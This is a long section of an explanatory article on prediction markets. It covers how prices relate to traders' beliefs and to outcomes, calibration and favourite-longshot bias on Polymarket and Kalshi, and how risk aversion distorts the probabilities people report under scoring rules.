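The no-trade theorem does not apply to a market with an automated market maker, because the operator accepts trades that are likely to lose it money. People who agree about the probability can all trade on the same side. If everyone believes the probability is 0.9 and the market opens at 50 cents, risk-neutral traders with enough money will raise the price to 90 cents.

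The market can therefore gather private information from people who start with the same prior. Sethi and Vaughan cite a proof by Ostrovsky that risk-neutral traders in such a market bring the price to the probability that their pooled information supports. Iyer and colleagues obtained a similar result for risk-averse traders, under a condition on how smoothly prices respond to trades.

In the earlier example of the two doctors, the market opens at 50 cents, and the doctor with the clear scan raises the price to 90 cents. The other doctor infers from this that the scan was clear, combines that with the clear blood test, and raises the price to 98.8 cents.

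If the first doctor had only $10 and b were 100, the price would rise to just 54.8 cents. The second doctor could still infer that the scan was clear, because the only alternative, a bad scan, would have lowered the price. But if scans could be slightly or strongly reassuring, both kinds might lead to the same $10 trade, and the second doctor could not tell how much weight to give the scan.

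## What measured beliefs and outcomes show

Testing the models directly requires data on traders' beliefs as well as prices, and such data are scarce. There are many records of outcomes, but they show only how often events happened at each price.

### Prices compared with surveys

Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared prices with surveyed beliefs in three settings. In none of them did the survey cover the traders themselves.

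On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a Tradesports contract paying $1 if George W. Bush won cost 55 cents. Polls suggested that 62% of the public thought Bush was more likely to win than John Kerry. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed that traders held the same beliefs as the public and that these beliefs followed one of three standard distributions, such as a bell curve. For each distribution, they found the version that put 62% of beliefs above one half and cleared the market at 55 cents. The implied mean belief was 57% to 59% for risk-neutral traders with fixed budgets, 55% for log utility and just under 55% for γ = 3.

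This is weak evidence that prices match mean beliefs. The log-utility figure equals the price by construction, and if beliefs follow a smooth curve, a price near one half can differ little from the mean belief. The match comes mostly from the assumed curves. Without them, a price of 55 cents in Manski's model is consistent with any mean belief from 0.30 to 0.80, and adding the poll result narrows that range only to 0.34 to 0.78.

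The largest dataset comes from Probability Football, a free online contest in which players estimated each team's chance of winning in every National Football League game. An average of 1,320 players forecast each game over four seasons, giving 1.4 million forecasts. A player who gave a team probability q scored 100 − 400(1 − q)² points if it won and 100 − 400q² if it lost. A forecast of 0.5 always scored zero, while a forecast of 1 scored either 100 or −300. Players maximized their expected score by reporting the probability they believed.

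Tradesports prices for the same games were close to the players' mean forecast. Where the two differed, the price was farther from one half than the forecast, as the theory predicts for γ above 1. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated the prices that traders with the players' beliefs would have set, and found that the prices calculated with γ = 5 were closest to the actual ones.

That estimate is reliable only if contest players thought like Tradesports traders. Players risked no money, and only the top three won cash, so some gambled on extreme forecasts. About 40% of players gave a probability of 0 or 1 in at least a tenth of their games. Wolfers and Zitzewitz excluded these players and report that this made little difference. But some forecasts of 0 and 1 remained, and at a high γ the most extreme beliefs have the most influence on the price in the model.

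Better information among the traders could produce the same gap. Satopää's result implies that the average of many calibrated forecasts is too close to one half when the forecasters know different things. A market that pooled more of this knowledge would set prices farther from one half than the average forecast, whatever its traders' attitude to risk. The prices were hard to beat in a 2003 contest, where two mock entries that copied them from Tradesports and a play-money exchange placed seventh and ninth among almost 2,000 contestants.

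The third comparison used the Michigan Survey of Consumers, which asked people for the chance that a diversified share fund would rise by at least 10% in the next year. The mean answer was 31%, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Wolfers and Zitzewitz used S&P 500 option prices to estimate what a contract on such a rise would have cost, and found that a γ of 1 or 2 best reconciled that price with the survey answers.

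Ordinary households do not set option prices, and many of the survey's respondents had probably never traded an option. A risk premium should also keep the price of a contract on rising shares below the probability that they rise. A higher γ has the same effect in this model, so ignoring the premium makes the estimate of γ too high.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz concede that their comparisons are "not a particularly robust way to measure risk aversion", but conclude that the data fit moderate risk aversion and contradict Manski's model. The conclusion about Manski's model also needs some caution, because pooled information in the football market and a risk premium in the options market would both move prices away from one half, and so could hide an effect like the one he described.

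### Asking the traders themselves

The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency, randomly assigned 535 volunteers to a prediction market on world events, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal. The project recorded traders' beliefs by requiring them to state a probability before each order. The market used play money, and participants who were active on at least 25 questions received a $250 gift card however well they traded.

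The correlation between the order price and the trader's stated belief was 0.66 across 46,168 orders. In 16% of orders, traders offered to buy at a price above their stated belief or sell at a price below it. This happened in 13% of orders that opened a position and 28% of those that reversed one.

Theory predicts some of the reversals. A log-utility trader with $100 who believes 0.9 buys 95 contracts at 70 cents. If the price rises to 80 cents, the trader has $109.50 and wants to hold only 68 contracts, so they sell 27 at a price they consider too low. Opening a position on the wrong side of one's own belief is harder to explain. Some people may be careless, or may not trade on the beliefs they report. Mantovani and Filippin saw a similar mismatch in their laboratory markets.

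The price was also more accurate than a simple average of the same people's beliefs. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for 113 questions, on the same scale used earlier for the 2024 election markets.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of all stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Most recent 20% of beliefs only | 0.125 |
| The same, with more weight on people with good records | 0.109 |
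| The same, moved away from one half | 0.105 |

The simple average counts old opinions equally with new ones, so it is not the mean belief at any one time. Still, the price behaved more like an average that gives extra weight to recent and accurate traders. People whose stated beliefs were more accurate also earned more (correlation 0.55), which supports the idea that weighting by wealth can improve a forecast.

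The small difference between the market price and the best combination of beliefs was not statistically significant. But averaging the two gave significantly better forecasts than the price alone. The price therefore left out some of what its traders knew, so it failed the best-probability test.

*Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov, 2017) reports a larger experiment in which different people made the two kinds of forecast. Over 2,400 people forecast 261 events after random assignment to markets or polls. Market prices were again more accurate than the simple mean of the polled forecasts, in both seasons.

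### How often cheap contracts pay out

In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analysed 588 million Polymarket trades made by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. For each purchase in a settled market, they calculated the return, before fees, from holding the contract until settlement. The result for long shots depends on how they average these returns.

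| What counts equally | Bought below 10 cents | 95% interval | Bought at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.83% |
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.28% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.39% |

An event here is a group of related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. Long shots did worse in events that listed many contracts and in events that attracted the most money. Counting each event once reduces the influence of both kinds of event. The average return on long shots is then not negative, but it becomes negative if long shots are defined to include contracts priced up to 15 cents.

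The loss of 19.3 cents per dollar came from a pricing error of less than a quarter of a percentage point. Buyers paid an average of only 1.17 cents per contract and got back an average of 0.94 cents.

When each contract counts equally, long shots paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, but their average return was negative. This can happen because a return is measured relative to the price, so the same pricing error changes the return more when the contract is cheaper. Suppose one contract costs 1 cent and has a 0.5% chance of paying $1, while another costs 8 cents and has a 9% chance. The first price is half a point too high and the second a full point too low, so on average the prices are too low. But the expected returns are −50% and +12.5%, which average −18.75%.

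Errors in percentage points were much larger in the middle of the price range. Contracts bought for 35 to 40 cents paid out 5.9 points less often than their prices implied, and those bought for 60 to 65 cents paid out 7.3 points more often. For someone who reads prices as probabilities, these errors matter more than the errors on long shots, unless they need an accurate probability for a rare event.

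The pattern also varied by subject. In politics and cryptocurrency, long shots lost money and favourites made money whether each contract or each dollar counted equally. Political long shots lost 16% by contract and 46% by dollar. In sports, the largest category by number of contracts, long shots had positive average returns by both measures, but neither return was statistically distinguishable from zero.

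Kalshi's long shots did far worse. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using each contract's final price and, where available, daily prices for up to ten days before that. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average after fees, while buyers of contracts costing more than 50 cents made small gains. A line fitted to the data implies that a 5-cent Yes contract paid out 3.4% of the time and a 95-cent one 96.5%.

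Part of the difference between the exchanges may come from Kalshi's one-cent price steps. At the minimum price of one cent, a buyer of a contract with a 0.2% chance of paying loses 80% on average. Fees explain little, since Kalshi's formula set the fee on a 5-cent contract at about a third of a cent. Kalshi charged this only to "takers", who accept an existing offer. "Makers", who post offers and wait, paid nothing during this period.

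Makers lost 9.6% on the average contract and takers lost 31.5%. These averages count each contract equally, so both groups can lose on average even though, before fees, every dollar one trader loses goes to another. Both groups did worse on cheap contracts than on expensive ones. On Polymarket, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe likewise found that, counting each contract equally, buyers of long shots lost 31% if they accepted an offer and 3.5% if they posted one.

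Older exchanges had less of this bias. Bürgi and colleagues cite research that found no bias on the Iowa market and found it on Intrade only for contracts well over ten days from closing. The bias on Kalshi may be shrinking, since the estimate for the first months of 2025 was less than half the estimate for 2024.

### Calibration by subject and time

Calibration changes with the subject of a contract and the time left before it closes. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* measures this with 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and the formula

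log-odds of the observed frequency = a + b × log-odds of the price.

Prices are calibrated if a = 0 and b = 1. They are too close to one half if b is above 1 and too extreme if b is below 1. The table shows estimates of b for Kalshi.

| Subject | Last hour | 12 to 24 hours | 2 days to a week | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
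| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Political prices were too close to one half at almost every horizon, on both Polymarket and Kalshi. With b = 1.83 and a near zero, events priced at 70 cents happen about 83% of the time. Prices on most other subjects were close to calibrated in the last few days but moved towards the same pattern at longer horizons.

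These numbers are less precise than they look because many trades concern the same event. Allowing for this makes the paper's standard errors roughly 50 times larger, and about half of the variation between its detailed estimates is then noise. Political contracts are especially likely to succeed or fail together. If the favourites win most states in one election, prices will look too cautious even if they were reasonable beforehand.

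In political trades on Kalshi, prices were too close to one half, and large trades were further off than small ones. For trades of more than 100 contracts b was 1.74, compared with 1.19 for single contracts. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the biggest traders are the best informed, but the difference was not robust on Polymarket.

In sports, Moshrefi found the largest errors in the last ten minutes before closing, when ice hockey contracts costing 10 to 40 cents almost never paid out. Moshrefi suggests that people holding losing positions pay extra for the opposite contract as insurance. But that would make favourites too expensive, and in these data they were too cheap.

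The way the study selects trades may explain much of the pattern. It groups trades by how long before closing they happened, but the market closes when the game ends, and nobody knows exactly when that will be. Suppose a hockey team is one goal behind with five minutes left and its contract costs 20 cents. If the team equalises, the game goes to overtime, and the trade may end up being more than ten minutes before closing. The trades on trailing teams that remain in the ten-minute group are therefore mostly on teams that failed to recover, so prices in that group could look badly wrong even if they were right at the time.

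Weather contracts showed the opposite error shortly before the outcome. *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) examined contracts on daily maximum temperatures in ten cities. Six hours before the day's peak, contracts costing 75 to 95 cents paid out about ten percentage points less often than their prices implied. Two days before the peak, long shots were overpriced, but only by about one point. Weather forecasts may make traders too confident about one temperature range.

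In July 2026, betting against the favourites in the last 12 hours would have returned 51% after fees, according to the same study. That figure comes from 184 simulated trades, has a confidence interval from 2% to 103%, and ignores the gap between buying and selling prices.

### Bets on several games at once

Even if individual prices are calibrated, the price of a combination may not be. A parlay pays only if all of several bets, called legs, succeed. If three independent legs each have a 50% chance of succeeding, the parlay has a 12.5% chance and should cost 12.5 cents per $1 of payout.

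Moshrefi compared the prices of 12,639 Kalshi parlays with the product of their legs' prices. Each parlay's legs were on different games and had between 30 minutes and four hours left, the period in which single contracts were well calibrated. The median parlay price was almost equal to the product for parlays with two to four legs. It was 7% higher with eight legs and 31% higher with eleven, although few parlays had that many.

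The parlays also won less often than their prices implied. Those costing 30 cents won about 24% of the time, and those costing 40 cents won about 30%. A markup on long parlays can't explain this, because a parlay that costs 30 or 40 cents usually has only a few legs. If its price equals the product of calibrated, independent prices, it should win about as often as its price implies. The legs that bettors chose must have won less often than their prices implied, either by chance or because popular teams were too expensive. The sample covers only 15 days, so chance is a serious possibility.

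### Which explanations fit

The football data suggest a γ above 1, which should make prices too extreme if beliefs are right on average. Most of the outcome data show prices too close to one half. Both findings can be right, because one compares prices with average beliefs and the other compares them with outcomes. In the earlier example, the two doctors with clear test results gave an average probability of 0.90 that the patient was healthy, but 98.8% of such patients were healthy. A price of 95 cents would be more extreme than the doctors' average belief but still too close to one half to match the outcomes.

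However, risk aversion alone does not explain the outcome data. If all traders had the same risk aversion γ, it would push prices in the same direction in every subject, at least when beliefs are roughly symmetric. Actual prices were too close to one half in politics, about right in sports for most of a contract's life, and too extreme in weather shortly before the outcome. For risk aversion to explain this pattern, political traders would have to be much less risk averse than weather traders, and weather traders would have to become more risk averse within two days.

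**Budgets and disagreement.** Wide disagreement combined with limited budgets fits the political data better. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, prices respond too little to news when traders start with different opinions. The table shows their results as values of b for news that multiplies the odds by four.

| Traders | Starting beliefs from 0.4 to 0.6 | Starting beliefs from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
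| Risk-neutral, fixed budgets | 1.18 | 2.00 |
| Log utility | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| CARA | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Political markets, where b is mostly between 1.3 and 1.8, look as if their traders disagree widely and bet most of their budgets, while sports traders seem to roughly agree. The degree of disagreement is a guess, because nobody has measured beliefs in these markets. Weather markets have a b below 1, which none of the traders in the table would produce.

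Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that long shots lost more in events where Polymarket lets traders share collateral between outcomes. When each contract counts equally, long shots lost 7.8% with shared collateral and 5.9% without it. When each dollar counts equally, they lost 25.8% and 9.8%. This is the opposite of what we would expect under a simpler budget explanation, that long shots stay expensive because betting against them ties up too much money.

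The comparison is between different events, so it does not show that sharing collateral makes the bias worse. Events with shared collateral tend to be contests with many candidates, which may attract more people who like long odds. The result also seems to conflict with Gebele and Matthes's finding that near-certain contracts traded closer to $1 in such events, although they excluded contracts whose prices later reversed sharply.

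Other evidence counts against the simple budget account. Bürgi and colleagues found a clear bias in the final prices before closing, when a seller would soon have been paid. On Polymarket, long shots lost most in the contracts that had already been traded most, where a lack of money should matter least.

People who enjoy risk might knowingly accept poor returns on long shots. To find such people, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe identified the tenth of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy long shots. In the following month, those accounts made 26.6% of all long-shot purchases by value and lost 22.0% on them, while other buyers lost 20.3%. The authors conclude that a stable group of risk-lovers does not explain the long-shot bias, because its members do not bear an unusual share of the losses.

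Equal returns are weak evidence against love of risk, since everyone who buys at an inflated price loses at the same rate, whatever their reason. A better objection is that other accounts made nearly three quarters of the purchases, so if love of risk is the explanation, a taste for long odds must be common among people who act on it only occasionally. Some buyers may also have planned to sell before the outcome. Long shots that were bought through posted offers and had later prices available traded about 7% higher a day after purchase, but lost 36% if held to the end.

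People who treat a 3% chance as if it were 5% will overpay for long shots and underpay for favourites. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe give two reasons to doubt that such misjudgments explain Polymarket's errors. The stronger is that a general human tendency to misjudge probabilities should also appear in sports markets, and on Polymarket it did not. They also object that the error should be greatest near 0 and 1, whereas Polymarket's errors were greatest in the middle. This objection is weaker because errors measured in percentage points have to shrink near the ends, where a price cannot go below zero or above $1.

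Bürgi and colleagues model traders who disagree with one another and misjudge probabilities. Traders with more extreme beliefs accept existing offers (takers), while others post offers and wait for a better price (makers). This explains why takers do worse than makers. To explain why makers also lose on cheap contracts, they add a small tendency to overestimate low probabilities. The model matches the Kalshi data with only modest disagreement, but they chose its settings to fit those data, so the match is not an independent test.

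Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, finds from 41.6 million Kalshi trades that people bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle No. In the Kalshi data used by *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, only 38% of all contracts and 24% of weather contracts settled Yes. Since Yes is often the long shot, a preference for Yes can resemble a preference for long odds. Cheap No contracts would distinguish the two, because they should be overpriced if people prefer long odds but underpriced if they prefer Yes.

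Wide disagreement seems to best explain the long-shot losses in political markets, and overconfidence in forecasts seems to best explain those in late weather contracts. Long-shot losses elsewhere probably have several causes. Even the most active and longest-established fifth of Polymarket accounts lost 21.6% on long shots, compared with 38.3% for the least experienced fifth.

### What recalibration recovers

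Someone with enough past data can correct a price by replacing it with the frequency at which similar contracts paid out. For political contracts a week before the outcome, this changes a price of 70 cents to about 83%. The corrected figure estimates how often such events happen, not what traders believe. If traders have log utility and their wealth is unrelated to their beliefs, their mean belief is still 70%. In Manski's model, it could be anywhere from 49% to 91%.

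The corrected figure equals the mean belief only if traders are right on average, as Ali assumed for horse races. Checking that assumption requires data on beliefs. The Probability Football data show how prices relate to the players' forecasts, but that relation alone cannot show which is more accurate.

Recalibration does not recover the best probability either. It treats every 70-cent political contract at a given horizon alike, even if some traders know that one is much more likely to pay out than another. It can also fail on new data. Qiu and Qiu fitted a flexible correction to weather prices up to the end of May 2026 and applied it to July. The average Brier score, log loss and a third measure improved slightly, but none by a statistically significant amount. The Good Judgment Project found that moving its market prices away from one half did not improve them, although the same adjustment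 improved the averaged beliefs.

The correction in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* depends on the subject, the time left and the size of the trade. Its model predicts b reasonably well for a single missing combination of these three factors, but poorly for a subject absent from its data. A correction estimated from elections may therefore be of little use for contracts on a new subject.

A contract's full history of prices and volumes contains more information than its latest price, but interpreting it requires assumptions about who is trading. *Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems* (Madrigal-Cianci, Monsalve Maya and Breakey, 2026) models a market with an unknown mix of informed traders, manipulators and people who trade at random. If the price rises steadily, informed traders may be buying because the event will happen, or misguided traders may be buying although it will not. If the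 model allows either possibility, the same price history fits both outcomes equally well. The paper avoids this ambiguity by assuming that traders classed as informed move the price towards the truth. Researchers can use settled contracts to test that assumption for a class of markets, but they cannot test it for a particular contract whose outcome is still unknown.

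## Scoring rules when the forecaster is not risk-neutral

To learn people's beliefs, researchers can ask each person for a probability and pay them according to the outcome. The payment formula is called a scoring rule, and it is proper if a risk-neutral forecaster maximizes their expected payment by reporting their true belief. Forecasters don't need a trading partner, so one person's money and opinions don't affect another's report, but each report still depends on the forecaster's attitude to risk.

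### Why a risk-neutral forecaster tells the truth

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports r. The quadratic rule pays S × (1 − error²), where S is the largest possible payment. The error is 1 − r if the event happens and r if it does not. The expected payment is

S[q(1 − (1 − r)²) + (1 − q)(1 − r²)] = S[1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²].

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r = q. Any other report lowers the expected payment, so the rule is proper.

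The logarithmic rule pays A + b ln r if the event happens and A + b ln(1 − r) if it does not. The derivative of the expected payment is b[q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r)], which is zero only at r = q, so this rule is proper too. But the forecaster's losses have no limit. Reporting 1% for an event that happens loses 4.6b, and reporting zero loses an infinite amount.

Under the quadratic rule, a small misreport costs little. Reporting a probability ten percentage points away from the forecaster's belief reduces the payment by 1% of S on average, or ten cents if S is $10.

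### How caution changes the report

A risk-averse forecaster maximises expected utility instead. Let W₁ be their total wealth if the event happens, including the payment, and W₀ their wealth if it does not. At the best report, raising r slightly must add as much expected utility in one outcome as it removes in the other:

q × 2S(1 − r) × u′(W₁) = (1 − q) × 2Sr × u′(W₀).

Rearranging gives

r/(1 − r) = q/(1 − q) × u′(W₁)/u′(W₀).

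The reported odds are the true odds multiplied by the ratio of a dollar's value in the two outcomes, as in the earlier formula for state prices. *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) proves this for a broad class of proper rules.

A report of one half pays the same whether or not the event happens, so it carries no risk. A risk-averse forecaster who reports more than one half will be richer if the event happens, so an extra dollar is worth less to them in that outcome, and they lower their report. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that when such a forecaster has no other stake in the event, the report always lies between their belief and one half, and that more risk-averse people report closer to one half.

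Take a log-utility forecaster with no other wealth who believes 0.80. The true odds are 4 to 1, and the best report solves

r/(1 − r) = 4 × (1 − r²)/(1 − (1 − r)²),

which gives r = 0.695. An honest report would pay 0.96S or 0.36S. The cautious one pays 0.91S or 0.52S, giving up a little in the likely outcome for a larger gain in the unlikely one.

For a CARA forecaster, only the difference between the two payments matters. That difference is S(2r − 1), so

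log-odds of report = log-odds of belief − aS(2r − 1).

The distortion depends on risk aversion multiplied by the stake. For the CARA trader in earlier examples, with a = 0.01 per dollar, the last three columns of the table correspond to maximum payments of $10, $100 and $500.

| Belief | Log utility, no other wealth | CARA, aS = 0.1 | CARA, aS = 1 | CARA, aS = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.560 | 0.595 | 0.567 | 0.529 |
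| 0.80 | 0.695 | 0.791 | 0.720 | 0.599 |
| 0.95 | 0.847 | 0.946 | 0.896 | 0.707 |

Under the logarithmic rule, a CARA forecaster reports their true log-odds divided by 1 + ab, the same result as for a CARA trader in an LMSR market that opens at 50 cents. With ab = 1, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.80 reports 0.667.

Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, scaled the rules so that each pays the same as the others for a correct forecast made with certainty and for a report of complete ignorance. With CARA utility, the logarithmic rule distorted reports the least in many situations, but not in all. If the quadratic rule has aS = 1 and the logarithmic rule is scaled to match, a forecaster who believes 0.80 reports 0.720 under the quadratic rule and 0.735 under the logarithmic one. A forecaster who believes 0.99 reports 0.975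 and 0.967 respectively, so the quadratic rule distorts that report less.

Bickel also found that the distortion in reported probabilities was often minor. This suggests that small payments cause little distortion, but the size of the effect depends on the utility function as well as the stake. Bickel cites an earlier calculation by Murphy and Winkler in which a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.9 would report about 0.64.

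Risk aversion affects a market price and an average of reports differently. The earlier optimist and sceptic, who believe 0.9 and 0.5, set a price of 75 cents if both have the same CARA utility. Under a quadratic rule with aS = 1, they would report 0.825 and 0.5, which average 0.66. Their mean belief is 0.70, so the market price is too far from one half and the average report is too close to it. The difference arises because a trader can avoid risk by not trading, while a forecaster under the scoring rule avoids it by reporting one half.

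### Reports on several outcomes

With three or more outcomes, risk aversion makes the reported probabilities more equal, but not all of them move towards the uniform value. In an example from Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, a forecaster believes three outcomes have probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65. With the logarithmic rule and ab = 1, each report is proportional to the square root of the belief, so the forecaster reports 0.347, 0.142 and 0.511. The first report is above the uniform value of one third, although the belief was below it.

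This can lead a firm that trusts the reports to prefer the worse of two prospects. Suppose a project will gain $40 million, lose $90 million or lose $100 million, and the firm goes ahead if the expected profit is positive.

| Forecaster's beliefs (gain $40m, lose $90m, lose $100m) | Reports | Expected profit by beliefs | Expected profit by reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0, 0.10 | 0.75, 0, 0.25 | $26.0m | $5.0m |
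| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.68, 0.16, 0.16 | $26.5m | −$3.3m |

The second set of beliefs is better, since it replaces half the risk of the largest loss with the risk of a smaller one. Yet the firm would approve the project with the first set and reject it with the second, because splitting the bad outcome in two gives the forecaster two small probabilities to exaggerate instead of one. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that, under weak conditions on the scoring rule, such reversals are possible whenever there are more than two outcomes. They cannot occur with two outcomes, because a forecaster who believes an outcome is more likely always reports a higher probability for it.

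### Stakes in the event itself

A forecaster who would lose money if the event happened can use the report as insurance. Suppose someone with log utility has $100, would lose $50 of it in a recession, and thinks a recession is 50% likely. Under a quadratic rule with S = $10, their best report is 0.643. Risk aversion moves the report away from one half in this case because a higher report pays more in a recession, when they have less money.

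Cutting the payment makes this worse. With S = $1 the report is 0.664, and as S approaches zero it approaches 0.667, the state price for this person. A tiny scoring-rule payment has the same effect as a tiny trade, so the report depends on both what the forecaster believes and what a dollar is worth to them in each outcome.

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, attribute the problem of outside stakes to Kadane and Winkler (1988). They also cite a proof by Karni and Safra (1995) that no scoring rule can solve it unless the researcher knows the forecaster's utility function completely. Such stakes rarely matter for laboratory questions about coloured balls, but they could matter a great deal when a bank's economists forecast a recession or a campaign's staff forecast an election.

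### Smaller payments and flat fees

When forecasters have no outside stake, the simplest remedy is to pay them less. For a CARA forecaster with a risk-aversion coefficient a of 0.01 and a belief of 0.80, cutting the payment scale S from $100 to $10 reduces the distortion in the reported probability from eight percentage points to one.

Reducing S does not change the reports of CRRA forecasters with no other wealth. Halving S halves their wealth in both outcomes, so the ratio of marginal utilities stays the same and a log-utility forecaster still reports 0.695. If the log-utility forecaster also counts savings of 10 times S, the report is 0.791, and with savings of 100 times S it is 0.799. A flat fee of the same size as the savings would have the same effect. Whether small payments work therefore depends on whether people judge the payment alone or together with everything they own, as it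 did for the trader with $50,000 in savings and a $100 deposit.

Smaller payments also give forecasters less reason to think carefully. With S = $1, a forecaster who is off by ten percentage points loses an average of one cent.

### Paying in chances of a prize

Another remedy is to fix the prize and let accuracy determine the chance of winning it. Others had proposed this method for particular cases, and Hossain and Okui (2013) generalized it in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*. After the forecaster reports a probability and the event is settled, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. The forecaster wins if their squared error is below that number, which happens with probability 1 − error².

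If u(win) and u(lose) are the utilities of the two possible payments, the forecaster's expected utility is

u(lose) + [u(win) − u(lose)] × [1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²].

The first bracket is positive for anyone who prefers winning, and the report does not change it, so the best report is r = q whatever the shape of the utility function. The argument requires only that the forecaster prefer a higher chance of winning.

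Outside stakes still distort reports, because the prize may be worth more to the forecaster in one outcome than in the other. The person who would lose $50 in a recession would report 0.657 if the prize were $10, compared with 0.643 under the quadratic rule.

Hossain and Okui tested the method on 153 students in Japan. Each student saw the exact mix of coloured balls in an urn, and so could work out the true probability of drawing a particular colour. They each reported a probability once under each payment method. When the true probability rose by ten points, reports rose by 8.4 points on average under the quadratic rule and by 9.2 points under the lottery. More risk-averse students misreported by more under the quadratic rule, but not under the lottery.

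The analysis left out about a tenth of the reports as missing or abnormal, and every participant had seen both rules, which could have hinted at the experiment's purpose. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, avoided both problems by keeping every report and comparing 120 people according to the rule they saw first. When the true probability was not one half, risk-averse participants were off by an average of 15 points under the quadratic rule and nine under the lottery. The difference was not significant for risk-neutral participants, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that risk-loving participants will exaggerate under the quadratic rule. The difference was not significant for them either, but there were only 17 of them.

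Other tests of lottery payments have had conflicting results. Hossain and Okui cite an experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1999) in which people's behavior was further from risk-neutral with lottery rewards than with money. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, found that lotteries made people report as if they were risk-neutral under a quadratic rule.

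### When explaining the payment makes reports worse

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report more truthfully when they understand the lottery. The computer chose a red or a blue urn. Participants knew the chance that it was red, such as eight in ten, and only had to report that number. The researchers told everyone that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning $8, but gave groups of about 60 different amounts of detail.

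| What participants learned about the payment | False reports |
|---|---|
| Only that accuracy maximises the chance of winning | 21.7% |
| A verbal description of the procedure as well | 24.5% |
| The exact chances of winning for each possible report | 41.5% |
| Exact chances, plus a calculator that combines them | 32.5% |

In another group, participants learned their chances only from feedback after each round. The share of their reports that were false rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

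When participants had full information and the odds were uneven, most errors were towards one half. Someone who knows that the chance of red is 80% and reports 0.8 has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. Reporting 0.7 changes these to 91% and 51%. This lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, because blue is much less likely, but it can look like a good exchange because it adds 15 percentage points if the urn is blue and takes away only 5 if it is red. Reporting one half guarantees a 75% chance either way, and some participants said they chose it for this reason.

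Expected-utility theory cannot explain these errors, since the lottery should make risk attitudes irrelevant. Participants' measured risk attitudes also did not predict who misreported. The calculator helped, so some people probably failed to combine the two chances correctly. Others may dislike having a low chance of winning in one of the outcomes, even when accepting it gives them the best chance overall.

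In a separate test, Danz and colleagues removed the question about beliefs and asked 162 people to choose among the pairs of lottery tickets. When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, about half chose a pair closer to even than the best pair.

These results do not contradict the earlier experiments, which compared two payment rules rather than two levels of explanation. The lottery may reduce errors caused by risk aversion but leave others. When Danz and colleagues tested the quadratic rule, explaining the payments again increased false reports, from 26% to 39%, and risk attitudes again did not predict them. Reports close to one half are therefore not good evidence of risk aversion by themselves, although they are often treated as such, and an estimate of γ based on them could be badly wrong.

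Repeating a number may be a poor test for questions people have to think about, but Danz and colleagues also asked participants to update their estimates after seeing balls drawn from the urn. When the correct answer was neither near certainty nor exactly one half, participants with full information reported exactly one half 11.6% of the time, compared with 2.9% for those without it.

The distortion can also change a study's conclusions. The researchers repeated an experiment on gender and competition with 142 students, who estimated their chance of having won a four-person contest. When students were given no payment details, men's estimates were 15 percentage points higher than those of women who performed equally well. The gap was four points, and not statistically significant, when they were given the details.

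Telling participants less about the payments gave better data in these experiments, but Danz and colleagues are uneasy about incentives that work only when people do not understand them. They suggest asking simpler questions, such as which outcome is most likely or whether the probability exceeds 30%, with a clear reward for the right answer.

### Correcting the reports

Researchers can also leave the payment unchanged and try to correct the reports afterwards. If they know a forecaster's utility function and outside wealth, they can run the odds formula backwards to recover the forecaster's belief. For example, a CARA forecaster with aS = 1 who reports 0.720 must believe the probability is 0.80. For a group, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller propose an estimator of the mean belief that requires only the distribution of risk attitudes.

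*A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2009) also allows for departures from expected-utility theory. Hossain and Okui describe its method as a two-step procedure. The forecaster first reports on many events with known probabilities, such as draws from an urn, under the quadratic rule. The researcher then uses these answers to correct the same person's report on the event of interest. If someone reports 0.72 whenever the true probability is 0.80, the researcher treats their 0.72 for a recession as 0.80. *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?* (Sonnemans and Offerman, 2001) had earlier corrected reports for both risk attitudes and the tendency to give some probabilities too much weight.

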